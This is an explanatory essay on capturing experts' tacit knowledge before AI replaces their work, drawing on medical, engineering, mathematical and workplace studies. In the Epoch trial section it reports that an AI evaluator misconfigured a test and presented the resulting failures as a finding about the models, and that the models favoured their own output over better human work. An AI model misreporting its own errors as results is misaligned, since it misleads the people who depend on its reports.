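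Newer evaluations check whether a model's performance depends on clinicians' orders. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of a model by Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital software, on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. The first version had used antibiotics as a predictor. The second had an AUC of between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system. The range was 0.80 to 0.90 when only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture were counted, so most of the model's performance did not depend on those orders. The size of the drop can depend on the definition of sepsis and on which order is used as the cut-off. Under one definition in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, stopping at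 the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75, while stopping at orders for cultures and antibiotics made no difference.

Anyone planning to replace a practice can run the same check by testing the system using only data recorded before a practitioner first acted. If its score drops sharply, the system depends on the practitioners it is supposed to replace.

### A test for private information

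Other knowledge leaves almost no trace. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineer Mary Shaw (2026) describes a visit to a chemical plant that had just brought all its readings together in a central control room. The room gave managers less control than they had expected, because experienced operators had been anticipating problems from a new smell, a change of sound or a whiff of oil as they walked around the plant, and now they were sitting in the control room. No AI system was involved, but Shaw uses the plant as an analogy to argue that, for AI too, such knowledge casts only "scant shadows" into the digital record.

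Private information is by definition missing from the records, but its effects can still show up in them. If a doctor treats patients with identical records differently, and those choices keep turning out to be right, the doctor must be using something the records leave out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a statistical test. For each past case, the test needs the records available to an algorithm (X), the expert's decision read as a prediction (Ŷ), and the actual outcome (Y).

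The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that Y is independent of Ŷ given X. In other words, once we know what is in the records, the expert's decision tells us nothing more about the outcome. The test has five steps:

1. Pair up cases whose records are identical or as similar as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin, and if it lands heads, swap the expert's two decisions. Count the errors again.
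4. Repeat the third step many times, such as 1,000.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions did better than the real ones, settling ties at random. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

If the null hypothesis is true, the expert's real decisions should perform as well on average as decisions shuffled among patients with identical records. A very small p-value means luck is unlikely to explain how well the expert told such patients apart.

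In an invented example, a hospital has 100 pairs of patients with matching records. In 94 pairs, swapping the doctor's two decisions does not change how many are correct, because the doctor made the same decision for both patients or because both had the same outcome. In the other six pairs, the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two became seriously ill. The doctor admitted the patient who became seriously ill in five of these pairs and the other patient in the sixth.

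Six coin tosses can fall in 64 equally likely ways. One of these gives the right answer for all six pairs, which beats the doctor's score of five, and six tie that score. Counting half of the ties gives 4 out of 64, a p-value of about 0.06, which is slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the doctor had been right on all six pairs, the p-value would have been just under 0.01.

### Doctors and gastrointestinal bleeding

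Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals in one academic health system between 2014 and 2018. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The comparison algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that uses nine facts about a patient, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to return to hospital within 30 days.

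| Pairs compared | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

The first row has the same counts as the invented example. In every row except the last, both patients in each pair had identical values for all nine facts. The last row includes 265 pairs whose values were only similar.

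The doctors were using information that the nine facts did not capture, and no algorithm trained on those facts alone could fully replace it. However, only 44 of the 1,000 matched pairs could count for or against the doctors, partly because they admitted 86 per cent of all patients and so rarely treated the two patients in a pair differently. The test also did not measure how many patients benefit from the extra information.

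The result also depends on which records the algorithm receives. The Glasgow-Blatchford score leaves out blood-thinning medication, which makes severe bleeding more likely and which a doctor can ask about. If a hospital added that question to its forms, part of the doctors' advantage might disappear. Free text, such as clinical notes, may already contain some of what the structured fields omit. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune language models to identify useful signals in text that existing predictions do not use. Once a test has found private information, searching the notes is an easy next step.

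### Why a less accurate expert can still add information

The doctors were less accurate than the score. Their decisions were correct for 55 per cent of patients, whereas admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60 per cent. That rule would have admitted 98 per cent of the patients who had a bad outcome, and the doctors admitted 99 per cent. Much of the doctors' inaccuracy came from caution. Only about 42 per cent of all patients had an outcome that justified admission, but sending a bleeding patient home is a worse mistake than an unnecessary night in hospital.

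Alur and colleagues model an outcome as the sum of a recorded part, an unrecorded part and noise. The algorithm has precise measurements of the recorded part only. The expert observes both parts but can tell only whether each is positive or negative.

Suppose the recorded part is 4 and the unrecorded part is 1, so the outcome is 5, ignoring noise. The algorithm predicts 4. The expert, who counts each positive part as 1 and each negative part as −1, predicts 2. If the unrecorded part is −1 instead, the outcome is 3, the algorithm still predicts 4, and the expert predicts 0. The expert is less accurate in both cases, but only the expert's prediction changes with the unrecorded part. A manager who compared only their accuracy would miss this and might remove the only source of information about the unrecorded part.

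### What the test cannot show

The test assumes that the expert's decision does not affect the outcome, which is not true in the asthma case. Suppose two pneumonia patients have identical records, a doctor notices that one is in trouble and sends that patient to intensive care, and both survive. If we treat the doctor's choice as a prediction of death, it counts as one error, and swapping the two decisions still gives one error. The pair therefore adds nothing to the evidence, although the doctor may have saved a life. The bleeding study largely avoided this problem by counting urgent treatment as an adverse outcome. Another specialist usually decided on that treatment, so the emergency doctor's prediction did not directly cause the outcome.

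The test also needs an outcome for every case, but some decisions prevent anyone from seeing it. A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with the harder version, in which the decision maker also sees more than the records contain. The data can then generally narrow the algorithm's performance only to a range. An exact figure requires further assumptions, including that, among cases with the same records, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. That assumption is doubtful when the decision maker has private information.

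An organisation could run an AI system silently beside the expert and compare their choices. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this comparison between a decision maker and an adviser, in which an observer sees only the result of the option the decision maker chose. A scoring rule can identify the better informed of the two if they choose at the same time, but no such rule exists if they choose one after the other. The result is theoretical and assumes that both want to win the comparison, but it suggests that the expert and the AI system should each commit to an answer before seeing the other's. Babichenko also shows that a decision maker who is trying to pass such a test may make worse decisions, so running one on live cases for long is risky.

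Because the test takes one case at a time, it misses knowledge that a group holds by acting together, like the Balinese farmers' planting schedule. It also misses knowledge that prevents cases from arising. A nurse who notices that a patient is unsteady and walks them to the bathroom may prevent a fall, so the data contain no fall to examine. The operators in Shaw's chemical plant did much of their work this way.

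An expert may have something to add even when the test result is not statistically significant. In the bleeding study, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold with 100 pairs but passed it easily with 250 pairs from the same hospitals. If experts treat everyone with the same records alike, the test has no informative pairs. Long records, such as images, rarely match closely enough to pair, and loose matches can make experts seem to know more than the records show when they are only responding to differences in the records. Alur and colleagues warn against taking their test as a recommendation to automate.

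### From extra information to better decisions

Later researchers tried to find out where the extra information is and whether it is useful. Exact matching split a random sample of 2,893 of the bleeding patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore used larger groups. They grouped patients together if no model from a chosen family could usefully tell them apart, meaning that each model's predictions had almost no covariance with the outcome within the group. With a family of small decision trees, this produced seven groups.

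The doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups. But when the researchers added them to the predictions for 724 other patients, the average squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, not a significant improvement. The doctors' judgement helped much more in one group than in the others. A policy that consulted doctors only for that group would have automated 86 per cent of decisions. Among patients who had no bad outcome, it would have cut the share admitted unnecessarily from 77.0 to 53.6 per cent. But it would have caught only 97.4 per cent of the patients who had a bad outcome, and clinical guidelines expect at least 99 per cent.

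Experts can also add something when they see the same data as the algorithm. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists were no better overall at detecting collapsed lung tissue. But for 148 patients (29.6 per cent), all eight algorithms reported a collapse, and in this group the radiologists correctly cleared between 19 and 48 per cent of the patients who did not have one. They also missed between 7 and 27 per cent of the real cases. The radiologists had only the X-ray, so private information does not explain their advantage. A better model might learn to read the image as well as they do, but no model can recover information that nobody recorded, such as a smell. Some of the advantage may also come from habits that radiologists share, because the reference labels were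 the majority vote of five other radiologists.

The most direct criticism of these tests is that information has no practical value unless it changes what somebody does. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) measures that value as how much worse it would be to keep the model's choice after hearing from the expert. Suppose a model gives a patient a 60 per cent risk of disease, and the expert's opinion lowers it to 40 per cent. If treating a sick patient and leaving a healthy one alone are worth 1 point each, the model's choice is to treat. After the expert's opinion, treating is worth 0.4 points on average and not treating 0.6, so the opinion is worth 0.2. If treating a sick patient is instead worth 5 points, treating at 40 per cent is worth 2 points on average and not treating is still worth 0.6, so the doctor treats either way and the opinion is worth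 nothing.

Shah and colleagues compared how much radiologists' opinions improved predictions with how much they improved decisions, using 500 chest X-rays and 25 combinations of reader and condition (five radiologists, five conditions). When both kinds of error were weighted equally, the cases in which a reader's opinion improved the prediction most also tended to be those in which it was most valuable for the decision, within each combination. When unnecessary treatment was weighted five times as heavily as a missed case, the readers' opinions had any estimated value for decisions in only seven combinations, although the readers' knowledge had not changed.

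Their argument limits what a positive result from the expertise test can justify. A hospital that finds that its experts have private information still has to ask whether that information would change any decisions, and in which cases. By the same argument, the answer depends on today's costs and treatments. An opinion that changes nothing now could matter once a treatment becomes safer or a mistake becomes more expensive. If the experts have stopped practising by then, the hospital cannot simply start asking them again. It should therefore repeat the calculation with several plausible sets of costs before it lets the practice end.

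## Recording practical knowledge before the practice ends

If practitioners know something that the records lack, an organisation has to capture it while they are still doing the work. It can ask them what they do, copy it, or have newcomers work beside them.

| Approach | What it captures well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Asking experts** | Reasons, exceptions, and clues the experts can name | Steps so automatic that experts forget to mention them |
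| **Copying their behaviour** | Skill that shows in their actions, even if nobody can explain it | Reasons, unrecorded clues, and situations that never arose during recording |
| **Having newcomers work beside them** | Small tricks nobody thought worth mentioning, and shared standards | Nothing in particular, but it is slow and leaves the knowledge in people's heads, where an AI system can't use it |

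### Asking experts

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers and companies built expert systems, AI programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if–then rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, tested the program on cases, and went back to the specialist whenever it made a mistake.

Recording practical knowledge could work well in a narrow field. MYCIN, a Stanford University program, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists judged treatment advice for ten meningitis cases without knowing its source. They accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations and between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent of those from individual members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty.

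Getting rules from the experts took so long that Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the Stanford work, called it the bottleneck. Experts skipped steps they no longer noticed, or gave the textbook reason for a decision instead of the real one. They often remembered an exception only when the program got a case wrong, and adding a rule for it could make previously correct answers wrong.

Large language models have removed part of the bottleneck, since they can work from a transcript of ordinary conversation and nobody has to turn it into formal rules. But the expert still has to mention the clue. A broad question such as "How do you decide?" usually brings out general principles, so interviewers have developed ways to ask about particular events. One of these is the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues published in 1989 after studying fire commanders. In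 its later form it has six steps:

1. The expert picks a difficult case in which their own decisions affected the outcome.
2. The expert tells the whole story without interruption.
3. The interviewer tells it back, and the expert corrects it and fills in gaps.
4. Together they draw up a timeline and mark each point where the expert made a judgement or could have acted differently.
5. For each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, heard or smelled, what they expected to happen next, and what else they considered doing.
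6. The interviewer changes details of the case and asks what the expert would then have done, or what mistakes a beginner might have made.

In one of Klein's interviews, a fire lieutenant credited extrasensory perception with saving a crew. The crew was spraying a kitchen fire from the living room when the lieutenant ordered everyone out, just before the floor collapsed. Detailed questions brought out the clues behind the order. The room was too hot for such a small fire, the water was having little effect, and the fire was strangely quiet. The fire was burning in the basement below. Other researchers used this interview method with nurses who cared for premature babies, and the nurses described signs of infection that were missing from the medical literature of the time.

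The method depends on memory, and people who know how a case ended may remember their reasoning as tidier than it was. It also favours dramatic cases over the routine work that prevents them. It can't reveal clues that experts don't know they are using, as in the syphilis story, so someone may also have to watch them work.

### What documents leave out

Documents written by experts for other experts can also fail to pass on practical knowledge. Harry Collins's first study looked at British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser from Quebec. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins found that nobody built a working laser from written sources alone, or with help from a go-between who had not built one. Even scientists who dealt directly with a successful laboratory sometimes failed.

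In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave the example of a laser that needed a big, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. Anyone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long for the laser to work. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams show how parts are connected, not how far apart they are.

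One sentence about the lead would have been enough, so the missing knowledge was relational, the kind people can put into words. The case did not involve AI, but developers who train a system on manuals and diagrams may face the same problem. They can look for such gaps while the experts are still there to explain, by having a capable outsider try to do the job from the documents alone and noting where the outsider gets stuck.

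Scholars disagree about how much such cases prove. For about twenty years, laboratories in Britain and the United States could not match Moscow physicists' measurements of the quality of sapphire, a material being considered for mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors. Collins attributed at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge. One trick, revealed through personal contact, was to grease the thread holding the sapphire by running it across the bridge of the nose. However, Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial about the same dispute, called the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

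Working beside an expert can also help people design a machine. The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka described how Matsushita, a Japanese electronics company, struggled in the 1980s to make a home bread machine that kneaded dough properly. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with a hotel's head baker and noticed that the baker twisted the dough while stretching it. Engineers then added ribs inside the machine to produce a similar effect. Collins and a colleague, Rodrigo Ribeiro, later objected that the machine imitated one movement but did not contain the baker's knowledge. Its users still had to choose ingredients and judge the loaf.

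### Copying what experts do

Copying an expert's actions removes the need for the expert to explain them. In 1946 and 1947, engineers at General Electric developed record-playback, which did this with machine tools. A machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the tool's movements. Playing back the recording made the tool repeat them.

Numerical control, the rival of record-playback, started from a mathematical description of the part, which programmers turned into instructions for the tool. The US Air Force paid for its development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, argued that record-playback lost for social as well as technical reasons. It left managers dependent on machinists, while numerical control offered a way to move decisions from the shop floor to the office. According to notes on *Social Choice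 in Machine Design*, the military spent 62 million dollars on development alone, and the early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms.

Noble's critics give more weight to the technical reasons for choosing numerical control over record-playback. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that were very hard to cut by hand, and a recording could not be better than the performance it copied. Changing a design also required a new recording, whereas a programmer could alter a calculation. Noble accepted that record-playback had technical shortcomings but held that politics and institutions kept people from working on them. Later researchers also disputed that numerical control had lowered machinists' skills overall. The basic idea of record-playback remained in use in paint-spraying robots, which workers taught by guiding the arm through the movements.

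Record-playback stored the machinist's movements but not the sights, sounds and vibrations the machinist was responding to, so the tool repeated the same movements even if the next piece of metal was harder. Record-playback is only an analogy for AI, but AI systems trained on logs of experts' actions can have the same weakness.

Modern AI systems learn from many examples, so they can adjust to a new case if the recordings contain the clues the experts used. Text chats come close to meeting this condition because the agent and the customer communicate only through text that the company stores. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an assistant that a large software company gave to its support agents. The developers trained it on past chats and marked the ones handled by top performers, so that it would learn what those agents did differently. During live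 chats, it suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore.

The study covered 5,172 agents and about three million chats. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30 per cent among less experienced and less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

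Two further results suggest that the assistant was spreading the best agents' habits. The less skilled agents' messages became more like those of the highly skilled. When the assistant went down unexpectedly, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it, so they had apparently learned something.

This is direct evidence that AI can pass on know-how that nobody wrote in a manual, but weaker evidence that the experts are no longer needed, because people were still answering every customer. The gains were largest for problems that were fairly rare but common enough for the assistant to have learned from. When a new product brings new problems, someone has to solve them first, and the best agents have less reason to do so if everyone gets the credit.

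### Where AI has filled the gaps itself

AI has already helped to save a body of knowledge that its holders feared would die with them. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote its proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In 2015 Scientific American reported that perhaps only four living people understood the proof, all aged 66 or over. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," said one of them, Stephen Smith. The four and a few younger colleagues were writing a shorter, tidier version, but after more than thirty years they had published only about half of it.

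The articles left out things that the experts knew. Han (2026) reports in China Science Daily that mathematicians writing for specialists often omit conditions they have stated earlier, and expect readers to recognise when two definitions mean the same thing. Human readers also overlook misprints. A team led from Tsinghua University met these problems when its AI system translated four of the proof's main theorems into computer-checkable form, which took nearly a million lines of code by August 2026.

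On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom released a computer-checked version of the whole proof. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The agents wrote 43.1 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They found many small errors and 34 more serious departures from the published record that needed fixing. The most substantial was in an argument for one major theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, uses a different route for that theorem.

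The agents therefore filled gaps and corrected mistakes in the record as well as copying it. They could do this because the record contained most of the argument and they could use Lean to check each repair. Few practices have both advantages. No program can check a nurse's judgement in this way, and if a nurse's notes omit a clue, a plausible guess at it may be wrong.

The experts' understanding is harder to preserve than the proof. Ronald Solomon, another of the four, complained in 2015 that most mathematicians treated the theorem as a black box. Nobody is going to read 43.1 million lines, so people who want to extend the work will still have to learn the ideas behind the proof, though they can now do so knowing that it is complete.

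AI can also do some expert work well without anyone recording how the experts do it. Researchers often call the ability to choose a good experiment "taste", which suggests that it is hard to explain. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this ability in *TasteVal* with eight open-ended tasks from AI research. In each task, a person or a model decided which experiments to run and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

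The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest humans measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any smaller improvement, whereas one leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment.

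The tasks also gave everyone a quick, accurate score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model on four tasks, its efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The benchmark did not test whether models could choose a worthwhile problem. An AI classifier looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. It found none that used a component missing from the published literature, but it found none in the experts' submissions either.

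Models do less well on tests based on human judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of real laboratory projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next step. The best two agents met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory decided. One-sentence hints improved the agents' choices, so they seem to have had much of the relevant knowledge without recognising when to apply it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between two AI safety research proposals at a time. One leading model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers.

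These scores are hard to compare with TasteVal's, because a model that disagrees with the experts may be wrong or may have found something better. An organisation can decide what to record first by checking how well it can measure results. If it can measure them quickly and accurately, an AI system may learn the work by trial and error, and losing the experts' methods matters less. If the only measure is the experts' own opinion, their reasoning is worth recording with care.

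### Knowledge that never reached a dataset

Some knowledge has no written record for AI to repair. Deepak Varuvel Dennison's essay *Holes in the web* (Aeon, October 2025) describes Thannal, an organisation that revives natural building techniques in India. Traditional builders used local materials, including polymers they made from plants. Most of their knowledge was passed down by word of mouth in local languages, and often only a few elders still hold it. Thannal's chief architect, Dharan Ashok, told Dennison about missing the chance to learn how to make one kind of limestone-based brick because the last artisan who knew how had died.

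Better models would not have helped with the brick, and more data from the internet probably wouldn't have either, because so little of it is in the languages concerned. Dennison notes that more than 86 million people speak Tamil, but the language makes up only 0.04 per cent of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that developers use to train language models.

Recording a practice does not guarantee that an AI system will use it. Since 1992 an Indian organisation called SEVA has gone from village to village and documented more than 8,600 local practices in farming and animal husbandry. But funders question whether the practices are scientifically valid, and universities have little incentive to test them. Dennison also spoke to a senior leader at the organisation behind a chatbot that advises more than 8 million farmers in Asia and Africa. The chatbot relies mainly on government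 and international advice drawn from the research literature, so it leaves out local practices that might work but that researchers have not documented. The organisation behind it prefers recognised sources partly because they are easier to defend if something goes wrong.

That caution is reasonable, since some traditional practices don't work and a chatbot could spread a harmful one to millions of people. Dennison admits to doubting that a herbal remedy cured a tumour in his own family. The essay relies on interviews and examples, so it doesn't show how many of the missing practices are useful. Someone who records a practice can still make later testing easier by noting where people use it, under what conditions, what result they expect and when they would not use it. An AI system could then present it as an untested local practice instead of leaving it out or recommending it as established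 advice.

### Writing know-how down for AI agents

Modern engineering firms have the same problem. Much of what chip designers know is undocumented, such as why a team allowed an exception to a timing rule or how it worked around a power problem in one manufacturing process. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta and at American universities, argue in *Academia x Industry* that this mattered less when the people who held the knowledge also did the work. Designers learned some of it from one another by reviewing designs and fixing faults together. AI agents cannot use this knowledge unless somebody writes it down, and once agents do the routine work, designers have fewer chances to learn it.

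Lee and colleagues recommend three main ways of writing it down:

- Designers can state their requirements and assumptions precisely in specifications and constraints.
- They can turn judgements into automatic checks where possible. An experienced engineer decides, for instance, whether a timing margin is large enough or whether a broken design rule is harmless.
- They can write "skill files", which are instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular task. These should explain when to use a technique as well as how.

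Chip design suits this approach because it already has exact tests for many properties of a finished design. But Lee and colleagues say that turning human judgement calls into checks is a substantial engineering problem, and that the results are often specific to one company. Their paper reports experience and opinion, and they did not measure whether agents make fewer mistakes with the written know-how. Their claim that no improvement in models can recover expertise that nobody encoded is too strong as a general rule, since Axiom's agents recovered missing steps in a proof. The claim is more plausible for the history of a decision, because several reasons could explain the same exception and a model cannot determine which was the real one.

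A written rule also needs to include the reason for it. Suppose a skill file tells an agent to leave extra space around one part of a chip. The rule exists because of a fault in an old manufacturing process. When the company moves to a new process, an agent that has only the rule will keep wasting the space, while one that also has the reason can question the rule. An expert's exceptions to a rule are worth recording as carefully as the rule itself, because they show where it stops working.

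### Who owns a recording, and who agreed to it

Other people can make money from a recording of someone's know-how. In the customer-support study, the best agents supplied the most valuable examples and gained the least from the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for the data they provide. Employers usually own the logs of work done on their systems, so the workers may have no legal claim, and many may never learn that their work trained a replacement.

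Consent also affects how good the record is. An expert who thinks an interview will lead to their losing their job has good reason to leave things out, and the interviewer may not notice. An organisation is more likely to get full answers if it says beforehand how it plans to use them and offers something in return, such as payment or a continuing role in checking the system.

Consent is harder to settle when knowledge belongs to a community. An elder may be willing to explain a practice that others also consider theirs, or may agree to teach neighbours but not to help train a company's AI model. Withdrawing consent later is difficult, because deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

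Publishing a description of a practice can stop someone from patenting it, but it also lets anyone copy the practice, and AI developers may collect the text for training. In 1995 the United States granted a patent on using turmeric to heal wounds, something Indians had done for generations. India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research had the patent cancelled in 1997 by producing written evidence of the earlier use. India then built a digital library of traditional medicine so that patent examiners could find such evidence, but gave them access under confidentiality agreements instead of putting everything online.

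The Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement adopted in 2010, requires countries to take steps to ensure that people who use traditional knowledge about plants, animals and other genetic resources have the consent of the communities that hold it and share the benefits with them. It would not cover a timetable for flooding rice fields or a way of laying bricks. The terms for recording these depend on national law and on what the people making the recording agree with the community.

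Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, kept control of its data by making the recordings itself. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of speech from volunteers, which it used to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It holds the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which restricts use to purposes that benefit Māori.

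## Deciding which work people should keep doing

A recording preserves only part of a practice, and the rest survives only while people keep doing the work. An organisation that brings in AI therefore has to decide how much of the work its staff will go on doing. It can choose one of five arrangements or combine several.

| Arrangement | What it preserves | What it costs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
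| **Full replacement** | Whatever the system learned from the records | The practitioners' skill, and their ability to notice what the records omit | Someone can check results quickly without the practitioners, and nobody will need to do the work by hand again |
| **AI advises, a person decides** | The person's contact with each case, including clues the records lack | Most of the wages, and some independent judgement if people start accepting the advice by habit | The person perceives things the system can't |
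| **A person decides, then sees the AI's answer** | Independent judgement, and a record of it | More time per case | Mistakes are expensive and there is time to think |
| **Alternating periods with and without AI** | The whole team's ability to work unaided | Slower or worse work during the unaided periods | Skill fades slowly, and the team can choose safe times to practise |
| **A small group keeps working by hand** | The whole practice, including steps nobody has described | The group's wages, dependence on a few people, and everyone else's skill | There is too little manual work left to keep everybody in practice |

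The last two arrangements share out a limited amount of practice in different ways. Suppose 20 inspectors check 2,000 parts a month by hand, 100 each, and each needs to check about 50 a month to keep the skill. An AI system then takes over 90 per cent of the parts. If all 20 inspectors share the remaining 200, each checks only 10 and loses the skill, whereas four inspectors checking 50 each would keep it. Groups of four could also take turns, each checking parts one month in five, but this works only if the skill lasts through four idle months. These numbers are invented, and a real organisation would have to measure how fast its own people's skills fade, as researchers have begun to do with doctors.

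### The case for full replacement

Replacing people entirely with AI is often the cheapest choice, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in September 2026 that AI was becoming 13 times cheaper each year. AI systems can also do more of the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more freelance projects than their predecessors to a standard that a paying client would accept, in fields such as architecture and video.

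People are also inconsistent. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues asked underwriters at an insurance company to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and his colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with statistical rules. The rules were substantially more accurate in at least a third of the studies, and the experts in no more than about a sixth. The experts did relatively worse when they had also interviewed the person concerned.

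Some unwritten knowledge is false and harmful. In a 2016 study by Kelly Hoffman and others, about half of 222 white American medical students and junior doctors thought that at least one false claim about biological differences between Black and white people, such as Black people having thicker skin, might be true. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower and recommended less suitable treatment. Ending this practice is a benefit, but an AI system trained to match these doctors' decisions could learn it too.

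Keeping people in practice can harm the public if they make more mistakes than the machine. Suppose a laboratory tests 100,000 samples a year, and people make 5 errors per 1,000 samples while an AI system makes 2. Leaving 5 per cent of the samples to people causes about 15 extra errors a year. Suppose also that the system occasionally develops a fault that only the people testing by hand would notice, and that each unnoticed fault causes 500 errors. Testing by hand then prevents more errors than it causes if such faults happen more often than about once in 33 years. Nobody will know the rate in advance, so to justify either choice a manager would have to judge whether faults are more or less frequent than that.

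Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that managers tend to overestimate how much of their staff's ability AI has replaced, because AI's output is easy to see. They then hire fewer people, and only later find that nobody can diagnose an unfamiliar failure. The paper synthesises other people's research and has no new data. Part of its evidence is a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to measure the gains from a replacement instead of relying on impressions.

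### A trial on work with unwritten standards

Epoch AI has tested AI models directly on its own staff's work. Some of what Epoch expects from a chart or a research plan is found in past examples and colleagues' judgement rather than written rules. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round of tests, published in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee and had one attempt at each task, without human help.

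In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The paper reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding, and worse on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

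Epoch repeated the trial with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A manager choosing between them by that index would have missed a large difference in how well they did this work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they could not yet take over maintaining Epoch's standards.

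Epoch both set the standard and graded the work, and an outside client might have accepted some of it. A new employee would also normally get comments on a first draft. In the trial, models did not pick up Epoch's standards from the background material in one attempt, but they might learn them from repeated correction. The work people need to do is also shrinking. Epoch dropped a basic chart task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Full replacement is reasonable for that task, since anyone on the staff can tell at a glance whether a simple chart is acceptable.

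### Toyota's hand-worked lines

Toyota kept a small amount of manual work so that its people could improve the automated work. In a corner of its oldest plant, people took over from robots and hammered glowing metal into crankshafts (*Gods edging out robots at Toyota facility*, The Japan Times, 2014). Mitsuru Kawai, who had been at Toyota for about half a century, was in charge. When he was a novice, the most skilled workers were called *kami-sama*, or "gods", because they could make anything. Akio Toyoda, then Toyota's president, chose him to promote that kind of craft across the company's plants.

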